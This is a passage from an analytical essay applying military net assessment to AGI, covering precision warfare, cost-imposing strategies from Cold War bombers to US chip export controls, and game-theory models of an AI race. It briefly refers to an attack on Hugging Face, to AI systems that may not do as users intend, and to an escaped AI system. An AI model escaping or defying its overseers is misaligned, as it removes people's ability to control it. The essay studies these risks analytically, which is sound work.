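Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came closer to the test Marshall wanted, because both sides had precision weapons and ways of finding targets. Russia's first missile strikes did not paralyze the Ukrainian government or army, and the war settled into attrition along the kind of front line that Soviet theorists had expected to disappear. The war better fits a suggestion by the analyst John Stillion, reported by Watts, that widespread precision weapons could bring back something like 1914, when firepower caused very heavy losses among moving troops and made battles indecisive.

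The assessment treated precision warfare as something only rich states with satellites and large networks could do. In Ukraine, soldiers used drones that cost a few hundred dollars, many built from commercial parts. Watts anticipated part of this in 2011, when he warned about cheap guided rockets, shells and mortar rounds. Krepinevich was more accurate about countermeasures. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that, according to Ukrainian assessments, Russian jamming had cut the success rate of American Excalibur guided shells below 10 percent.

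Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, rejects the idea of a recent revolution. By Watts's summary, Biddle holds that no proposed definition identifies a revolution in conventional war since 1918. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that armies have since survived heavy firepower by spreading out, using cover and coordinating infantry with artillery and armor, and that new weapons are far deadlier against troops who do this badly than against those who do it well. He blamed the one-sided result of the 1991 Gulf War partly on Iraqi mistakes, and in 2023 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the war in Ukraine showed continuity with earlier wars. Watts objects that Biddle protects his claim by leaving out nuclear weapons.

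Biddle's case is strong on land, where troops can dig in, but weaker at sea, where a ship cannot hide from a missile once sensors have found it. In April 2022 Ukraine, with almost no navy left, sank the cruiser Moskva with missiles fired from the shore. Biddle and Krepinevich both think the way an army uses its weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. They disagree about whether the new ways of fighting are different enough to count as a revolution, but an assessor can accept the warning about large ships without settling that question.

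### Applying the four elements to AGI

ONA found the change early by reading what a worried rival wrote about American technology. Much of what officials read about AGI comes from the companies building it, which want to sell shares and subscriptions. Chinese military writing about American AI would be a useful check, though Ogarkov's case shows that a rival's warnings may also be arguments for a bigger budget.

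Krepinevich expected many of the key technologies to come first from commercial firms, but he assumed that the armed forces would be the main customer for the finished military system and would integrate sensors, computers and weapons into networks. He thought this skill at integration would be the hardest American advantage to copy. That assumption fails for AGI, because an AGI could do much of the integration itself and a company would own it. Even if the Pentagon reorganized perfectly, it could lose access to the AGI in a contract dispute like the one over Claude.

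The assumption that the technology is a tool is also failing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. None of Krepinevich's four elements covers whether a new system will do as its users intend. An assessor of AGI should add control as a fifth, because a country could have the technology, systems, concepts and organization and still be unable to rely on them.

AGI might also supply some of the other elements. In the 1920s, officers needed years of exercises to work out how to use tanks and carriers. Krepinevich hoped that computer simulations would let the military discard bad ideas faster. An AGI could also propose new concepts and test them in thousands of simulated battles, though whether the results applied to real war would depend on how good the simulations were.

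The assumption that organizations take decades to change may hold where people and equipment must change too. An AGI could design a better army in a week, but generals would still have to accept the design, promote officers who believed in it and replace equipment built to last thirty years. Fear of defeat can make such changes much faster. Ukraine ordered a separate branch for unmanned systems in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. The United States and China are not under that pressure in peacetime.

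Hacking units are an exception. A unit made up of AI agents would have no careers or old equipment to protect, so its commander could reorganize it in an afternoon. An assessor who applied the 1992 timetable to all of AGI would probably be right about tank divisions but expect change far too late in hacking units and the AI companies themselves. He should look there first for an organization built around the new technology.

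## Imposing costs on a rival, from 1980s bombers to AI chips

Krepinevich's assessment ended with four questions for senior officials to answer. Someone still has to turn a diagnosis into a competitive strategy, a plan that sets one's own lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses over many years. *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (Mahnken, 2014) describes one kind of competitive strategy, in which one side makes a move that leads its rival to spend more on a response than the move itself cost.

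The planner starts with something in the diagnosis that the rival is unlikely to change, such as an old fear or an armed service with a secure budget. He then looks for a move that the rival will feel bound to answer and can answer only at great expense. Afterwards he compares the two bills with a cost-exchange ratio:

ratio = extra spending by the rival / extra cost to oneself.

A ratio above 1 means that the rival paid more. The ratio counts only extra spending, so the planner has to subtract what each side would have spent anyway, and most claims of success become doubtful at this step. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman 2014) gives the example of HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that Britain developed in secret before the First World War. Germany had to alter its shipbuilding and redesign the Kiel Canal, and some historians count this as a British victory. But Britain had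 the largest navy, so its reforms also made 150 of its own ships obsolete, and the replacements cost up to 30 percent more than the previous class. At least one study concluded that the two countries had devoted about the same resources to the contest.

### Bombers against Soviet air defenses

Marshall and Loftus had already traced heavy Soviet spending on air defense to a lasting fear left by the German invasion. Bombers were a good way to exploit that fear. According to Ekman, an American air force colonel, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued in January 1966 for buying bombers partly because of the costs they imposed on Moscow.

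The United States also had suitable strengths, which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger listed for Congress in 1987, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. The Americans and their allies could launch bombers from many places around the Soviet border, they were better at producing aircraft, and their crews showed more initiative.

Because a bomber crew can choose where to cross a border, the defender has to guard all of it. The Soviet border was about 12,000 miles long, and low-flying aircraft made it much harder to watch. A radar on a 20-meter mast can detect a bomber flying at 10,000 meters from about 430 kilometers away, but the curve of the earth hides one flying at 60 meters until it is about 50 kilometers away. On flat ground, a single line of such radars along the border would need about 23 stations against the high bomber and about 190 against the low one. Cruise missiles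 made defense harder still, because a B-52 could carry 20 of them, each a small, low-flying target.

The Soviets fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft. Weinberger put the cost of the missile systems alone at $120 billion. Ekman compared this with the purchase price of the American bombers, from the B-47 to the B-2, and of the tankers that refueled them, which he added up to about $128 billion in 1987 dollars. The ratio of Soviet to American costs is then 0.94, which would mean that the United States spent slightly more than the Soviet Union.

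Both totals are incomplete, since the Soviet one leaves out fighters and radars and the American one leaves out crews, bases and modernization. More importantly, both include spending that would have happened anyway. The Soviets would have built some of the missiles without any prompting, and the United States would have bought many of the aircraft to deter a nuclear attack. The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions.

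| Share of Soviet missile spending that the bombers caused | Ratio if the US bought the whole fleet to impose costs | Ratio if the US would have bought three-quarters of it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 3.8 |

Nobody knows either share, and together they matter more than the totals. A planner should prefer to impose costs with weapons his country already needs, as the right-hand column shows. In that case, the bombers pay off if they caused more than about 27 percent of the Soviet spending.

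The same spending was also a heavier burden for the Soviets. The CIA estimated that their economy was roughly half the size of the American one, so equal spending took about twice the share of national income. But Walsh, in *Expenditure Debate*, gives reasons to distrust any figure for Soviet defense spending, including official secrecy, the uncertain value of the ruble in dollars and military work spread across several ministries. Ekman calls the bombers a "qualified success," which seems about right.

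### Weinberger's initiative

Weinberger tried to make such moves routine with his Competitive Strategies Initiative of 1986. In January 1987 he told Congress that deterrence should rest on American technology and doctrine "rather than on matching the Soviets tank for tank," the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. An office reporting directly to him studied how the Soviets set priorities and bought weapons, and looked for moves that would take 15 to 20 years to carry out. Stealth aircraft fitted the idea well. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* estimated that countering them could cost Moscow tens of billions of rubles.

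The initiative achieved less than its reputation suggests. Ekman quotes a review by David Andre, who found that the council in charge never recommended a decision directly related to the long competition with the Soviet Union, and the secretary never took one. The services had their own priorities and the budget was limited. Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, denied that the aim was to bankrupt the Soviet Union. He said the aim was to get more from American money and influence how Moscow divided its own. Dick Cheney dropped the term from his 1991 report to Congress, in which he declared the Warsaw Pact dead as a military organization.

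### Whether American moves changed Soviet spending

CSBA strategists led by Krepinevich later claimed that the B-1 bomber forced the Soviets to invest in air defense "at the expense of offensive capabilities." On this view, NATO was safer because the money the Soviets spent on air defense could not go to forces capable of invading West Germany.

The best objection comes from Marshall's own diagnosis. If the air defense service was powerful enough to get its money whatever the Americans did, it would have spent most of the $120 billion without the B-1. Ekman raises this possibility, and BDM's findings about the Soviet defense industry's influence support it. A rival's stubborn habits make its response easier to predict, but they also make it more likely that the rival would have spent the money anyway.

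In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, which counts against the view that American moves drove up the total. But CSBA's claim is about how Moscow divided its budget, and a flat total could hide a shift from offense to defense. Historians with access to the Soviet accounts could look for that shift. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and President Reagan revived it in 1981, so if Soviet orders for defensive weapons responded to the bomber program, they should have fallen after the first decision and recovered after the second. Carter bought cruise missiles in place of the B-1, which would make this pattern harder to detect. As of 2012, nobody had published a detailed case study of the contest, according to a book that Mahnken edited and Ekman quotes.

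A rival can also choose not to respond. Ekman thinks the Soviets stopped competing when they faced Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles, and that it prompted Mikhail Gorbachev to admit that his country could no longer afford to keep up. That may have been worth more to Washington than any amount of Soviet spending, but the cost-exchange ratio would be close to zero because the Soviets would have spent almost nothing in response.

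### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer, released slower chips that stayed within the limits. The government banned those chips a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

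The new administration changed direction more than once. It began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials in Washington apparently concluded that selling China an older chip could slow its push for independence while Nvidia's newest designs stayed out of reach. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January 2026. China and Macau could receive no more than half the quantity that American customers bought, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

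Beijing then became the main obstacle. In May the ten Chinese companies that Washington had cleared could buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Beijing was still discouraging them from buying and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason.

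The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to limit a different practice, in which Chinese companies rented restricted chips in foreign data centers. The department's earlier guidance was that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power. The new rule requires a license for chips going to any data center worldwide that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. This is strict, since large American data centers contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

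The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so nobody can measure the rule's full effect before February 2027. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier lobbied Congress for a law giving it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. The department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government.

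### Less computing or more expensive computing

Officials usually defend the controls as denial, meaning that China gets less computing power. Under cost imposition, China gets the same computing power but pays more for it. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 100 units of computing for $100, and the controls double the price. If the companies still buy 100 units, they spend an extra $100 and lose no computing. If they keep to their $100 budget, they get only 50 units and spend nothing extra. Real buyers will do something in between, and the more computing they give up, the less extra they will spend.

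#### Evidence of denial

China has far less computing power than the United States, partly because American companies spend far more, so the gap doesn't show how much the controls did. Statements by Chinese companies are more useful evidence. Anthropic quotes an executive of a large Chinese cloud provider who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic has a stake in the controls, but Chan, who is more critical of them, agrees that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term.

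Since December 2025, however, part of the shortage has been Beijing's choice. By the makers' figures, an H200 does about twice as many calculations a second as Huawei's new Ascend 950PR. The 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong could therefore do the work of about 1.2 million Huawei chips, and Chan reports that Huawei expects to produce only 750,000 this year. The 600,000 figure may be too high, because at about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported in December 2025, the chips would be worth $16 billion, far more than the Chinese sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. But even half as many would be a large sacrifice for a country short of computing power.

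Smuggling weakens efforts to deny China AI chips. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. Smuggling also imposes costs on Chinese buyers, since middlemen charge for the risk.

#### Chinese chips

Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures from the research company IDC that Chan gave Congress. This doesn't prove that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers, because their market share can rise without any growth in output. If Chinese companies had kept selling 10 chips while foreign sales fell from 90 to 14, the Chinese share would have risen from 10 percent to about 42 percent.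 Production plans are better evidence of growth. Besides Huawei's 750,000 chips, the chipmaker Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 in 2026.

Quality is a bigger problem. The controls keep Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they print the finest patterns in several passes with older ones. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of a fault, so fewer of the finished chips work. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity than a comparable American system. This is a fairly cheap solution in China, which has plenty of power. American planners exploited a Chinese weakness when they restricted chips, but they also pushed China toward a solution that takes advantage of its plentiful electricity.

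#### Efficiency

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. Chan describes models that use only part of their network for each word, methods that reduce the memory needed for long documents, and four-bit number formats, which save memory at some risk to accuracy. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

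Anthropic argues that such methods multiply computing power but cannot replace it, and that developers need a lot of computing power to discover them. This is largely convincing. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so an American company with ten times the chips can use them too. Efficiency still helps China spread cheap models through its economy.

### The cost-exchange ratio for chips

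China's main state chip fund gives a rough idea of how much extra money the controls led Beijing to spend. The fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion, or about $47.5 billion, in 2024. The second round was already 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan, so only 44 billion, or about $6 billion, would be extra, rather than the full $47.5 billion. Even that estimate is doubtful, because the second round followed Washington's first measures against Huawei and may have been partly a response to them.

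The cost to the American side is just as uncertain. China used to provide at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, and the company disclosed a $5.5 billion charge after the April 2025 restrictions (RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026)). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought China's AI chip market could reach $50 billion in the coming years. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive that month, said the rule would cost Nvidia nothing because other customers were already waiting for the chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

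Kress has the better argument as long as chips are scarce. A chip that Nvidia may not sell to Alibaba goes to Microsoft instead, so the controls cost the United States very little, and almost any extra Chinese spending produces a high ratio of Chinese to American costs. If demand weakened, Nvidia would lose sales that it could not replace. Suppose it lost $50 billion of sales a year, of which $30 billion would have been profit. Two years of that lost profit would exceed China's whole third fund, which is meant to last for many years.

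| Term in the ratio | Best available figure | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Chinese investment | $6 billion to $47.5 billion from the state fund | What Beijing would have spent anyway; local and private money |
| Extra cost of each unit of computing | None | How many Chinese chips work; what they really cost to make |
| Lost American sales | None to $62 billion next year | Whether other customers buy the chips |
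| Cost of Chinese retaliation | None | Whether and how China retaliates |

China also saves the money it no longer sends to Nvidia. If Chinese companies pay Huawei $70 billion for computing that would have cost $50 billion with American chips, the extra cost is only $20 billion, and most of the $70 billion stays in the Chinese economy.

Because of these gaps, any single figure for the ratio would be invented. The tariff on H200s is the only measure that clearly works through price. It could have raised at most about $600 million from the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, though Nvidia may have paid part of it by accepting a lower price. Washington would then have earned money from imposing costs on a rival, which it never did with a bomber.

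The US government also bears little of the cost of the controls, whereas it paid for the bombers itself. Nvidia's shareholders bear the lost sales, and other companies could suffer if China retaliates. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after Washington announced the November rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China could also revive its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, because its suspension of the ban was due to expire that month (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need these minerals, so the ban could cost American companies far more than it would cost China.

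### Where the Soviet comparison fails

A Soviet missile battery was useful for little except shooting at aircraft. Russia later sold such systems abroad and fired some at ground targets in Ukraine, but they never made the Soviet economy more productive. A chip factory can supply carmakers and phone companies as well as AI developers, and its engineers get better with practice. Part of the cost that American planners want to impose on China is therefore an investment, and a fair ratio would subtract its value from that cost.

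Critics of the controls make this their main argument. Huang said for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Chan says China's chip program sped up greatly with the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and the controls of 2022 and 2023. These persuaded Chinese officials and companies that they could no longer rely on American suppliers. Chinese developers who would have preferred Nvidia now help Huawei improve its products. Chan would keep the controls, but thinks they will not stop Chinese AI in the long run and that Washington should put most of its effort into strengthening AI at home.

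Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It launched its state fund and the Made in China 2025 plan years before the controls, and Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese companies will challenge the American lead in advanced chips. On this view, the United States gained a delay and lost only what Beijing was already determined to take. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited for years. Some of the money China spends on chips is also lost, as it was at Wuhan Hongxin.

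Beijing's treatment of the H200 helps the supporters more than the critics. If China would have stayed dependent on American chips as long as it could buy them, it should have accepted the hundreds of thousands that Washington offered. Critics can answer that Beijing let Nvidia take nearly the whole market before 2023, and that by the time of the offer three years of controls had taught it not to depend on Washington. Both points are sound, and they suggest that the controls sped up China's chip program but that lifting them now would not slow it down, so the policy of selling older chips to keep China dependent probably came too late.

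As with the bombers, the dispute depends on what the rival would have done if left alone. But Soviet air defense had no deadline, while an AI chip may be worth much more before AGI arrives than after. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If AGI arrived around then, that lead could matter more than any amount of money, and a better Chinese chip industry in 2035 would be no reason to give it up.

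One can estimate how long the delay has to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls cut China's computing power to 40 percent of what it would have been, but that its protected chip industry then makes that power grow faster. If the share left after the cut is s, and computing grows by a factor of h a year with the controls and g without them, China catches up with where it would have been after

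ln(1/s) / ln(h/g) years.

If s is 0.4 and growth is 2.4 times a year with the controls and 2 times without them, catching up takes about five years. The controls would leave China weaker if AGI came within that time and stronger if it came later. If the controls raised growth only to 2.1 times a year, catching up would take almost 19 years, and supporters of the controls would be right on nearly any forecast of AGI. If they raised it to 3 times a year, catching up would take just over two years, and critics would have the better case on most forecasts.

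An assessor should therefore focus less on how much Beijing has spent than on how quickly Chinese factories are improving. The assessor should look for the share of advanced chips that work when they leave the production line, though Chinese manufacturers have good reason to keep that figure secret.

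## Whether assessing AI as a competition encourages racing

A planner who tries to make China spend more on chips assumes that the two countries are rivals. A common criticism is that this way of thinking helps cause the race it describes. When an assessor tells leaders who is ahead in AI, they begin to fear falling behind, so they press for speed and cut the time developers spend on safety. The rival's leaders notice and do the same. After a few rounds, both countries are moving faster than either wanted, with less testing.

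There is fairly good evidence that competition weakens safety work, though it concerns companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, presents it in the September 2025 collection of essays on the AGI race that Perry World House and RAND commissioned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage grants that better procedures explain some of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. These companies compete largely with one another, and they knew who was ahead without a Pentagon assessment.

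### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

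A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care which team succeeds if e is 0, and thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

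s = µ / (en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when skill mostly decides the race. The table shows the formulas' results for µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
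|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% chance of disaster | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

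Armstrong and colleagues found it more surprising that, in their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team takes just enough risk to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so it takes hardly any precautions if the top two teams are nearly equal in capability.

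This looks bad for net assessment, which studies where both sides stand, but the fairer comparison is between the last two columns, because a government usually knows something about its own side already. With µ = 1, learning the rival's capability makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the danger at lower enmity. With µ = 2, two teams and full enmity, it raises the danger from 33 to 42 percent. The model therefore does not show whether an assessor raises or lowers the danger overall.

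Unlike real leaders, the teams in the model also never hold false beliefs. If e is 1 and the leading team is 0.6 ahead, it would choose a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40 percent chance of disaster. If its analysts exaggerated the threat and put the lead at 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 percent. An accurate report would therefore encourage more caution when the lead is comfortable, but would still encourage haste when it is narrow.

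### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who want the United States to speed up often argue that China will build AGI whatever Americans do. They are describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), identifies when this description fits.

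Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than half.

Suppose China keeps to the normal pace. By accelerating, the United States would raise its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, at a cost of c. Accelerating is worthwhile if

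(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In that case, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If c is larger than the left side, they are in a coordination game. Neither wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to, because both then incur c anyway. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, but both countries prefer caution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 12. If c is 5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is 20, it is a coordination game. An assessor who reports only which country is ahead draws attention to A and B and leaves out c. Leaders could then wrongly believe they were in a prisoner's dilemma. This is another reason to include each country's control of its own AI systems in the comparison.

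Other work reaches similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice if each side can trust the other. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the usual description given in its title. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game of this kind could create conditions for cooperation. But the result depends on the size of the shared danger, c, and someone who thinks c is small can use the same algebra to defend racing.

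The RAND model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which favors racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the second racer adds a further cost d to both countries. Matching a rival that races then makes sense only if the left side is greater than d. With the numbers above and a d of 15, the United States would do better to stay cautious even if China raced.

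In another version of the game, the countries collect smaller benefits from AI in each round until AGI arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma, a forecast that AGI is close makes restraint harder, because these smaller benefits then count for less. If c is 5, racing offers a net gain of 7 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the normal pace has to bring each country only about 0.8 more per round than racing for both to stay cautious. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to bring 7 more.

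Cooperation also requires each country to check what the other is doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that governments would refuse thorough inspections because they would expose military and industrial secrets. Brundage is more hopeful because frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could track. He admits that inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for.

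### Speed and exaggeration

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that moving faster could make war less likely by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI, provided that rivals can see enough of each other's progress. She concedes that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Brundage thinks speed itself leads to accidents and misuse as well as war.

They worry partly about different things, and an assessor could help with one while making the other worse. For example, a clear assessment showing a narrow American lead might prevent a war based on a misjudgment but still tempt both countries to skimp on testing.

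The political scientist James Fearon doubts that being first is worth so much. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Fearon argues that AGI would not change this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and could never test the attack beforehand. In the RAND model, a smaller military prize means a smaller A − B. If the difference were 20 instead of 60, the left side of the condition would be 4, and even a c of 5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Fearon's argument is strongest for conquest and applies less to a country that used AGI to dominate the world economy.

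Karl Mueller of RAND advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure, because decisions about war depend on what leaders believe. He adds that the US government has little influence over those beliefs compared with companies, which talk up AGI to attract investment. Marshall's practice of writing secret assessments for one reader, the defense secretary, has the advantage that they cannot alarm Beijing as long as they stay secret, although the budget the secretary requests after reading one could.

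### How officials have used the idea of a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI." The commission's annual report offered almost no evidence for this. In 793 pages it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. In a single sentence, the commission defined AGI both as AI at least as good as humans and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It also referred to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3."

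The commission did not follow Marshall's method. It had gathered little information about what China was trying to do with AGI, and it went straight to recommending a policy, which Marshall's assessors avoided doing. Its recommendation shows that people can call for a race without a proper assessment. The recommendation also did not itself set policy. When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission a year later, his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the program's purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

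A Pentagon memo on AI went further in January 2026, ranking the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make a similar choice.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected calls for a slowdown on 23 September, MeriTalk reported. He called slowing down "unilateral disarmament" and said of the American technology industry, "It's going to stay ahead." His remarks do not fit very well with the idea that leaders hurry because they fear falling behind, since he thought the United States was ahead and still wanted to hurry. Perhaps thinking in terms of a race favors speed whatever the assessor finds, or perhaps officials want speed for other reasons and choose comparisons that support it. Stanley also had an institutional interest in wider use of AI. He said that up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform,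 compared with about 80,000 AI users in the whole department before it was introduced.

Stanley was responding to a debate that Dario Amodei had intensified on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, lists his three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei was therefore treating the race as a coordination game, in which nobody wants to slow down alone, rather than proposing the unilateral slowdown that Stanley attacked.

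Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call. Both compete hard with Anthropic, so thinking competitively evidently does not rule out restraint. Companies near the front also have a selfish reason to favor a coordinated slowdown, because it could help them keep their positions. Trump was unmoved, calling opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" and arguing that American restrictions would benefit China. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place.

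Two days later, after Trump had met Xi Jinping, the administration announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, September 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November. The administration was therefore refusing to slow down while talking to its rival about shared dangers. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack by the other, but it would not let either check how fast the other was developing AI, a check that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for lasting restraint.

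### Wohlstetter's objection

Cold War critics made much the same charge against American defense analysts. They said analysts overestimated Soviet forces, Washington overreacted and Moscow responded in kind. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, rejected this account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He complained that nobody had made clear what the two countries were racing in. It could be total budgets, launchers, warheads, explosive power or accuracy, and these did not all move together.

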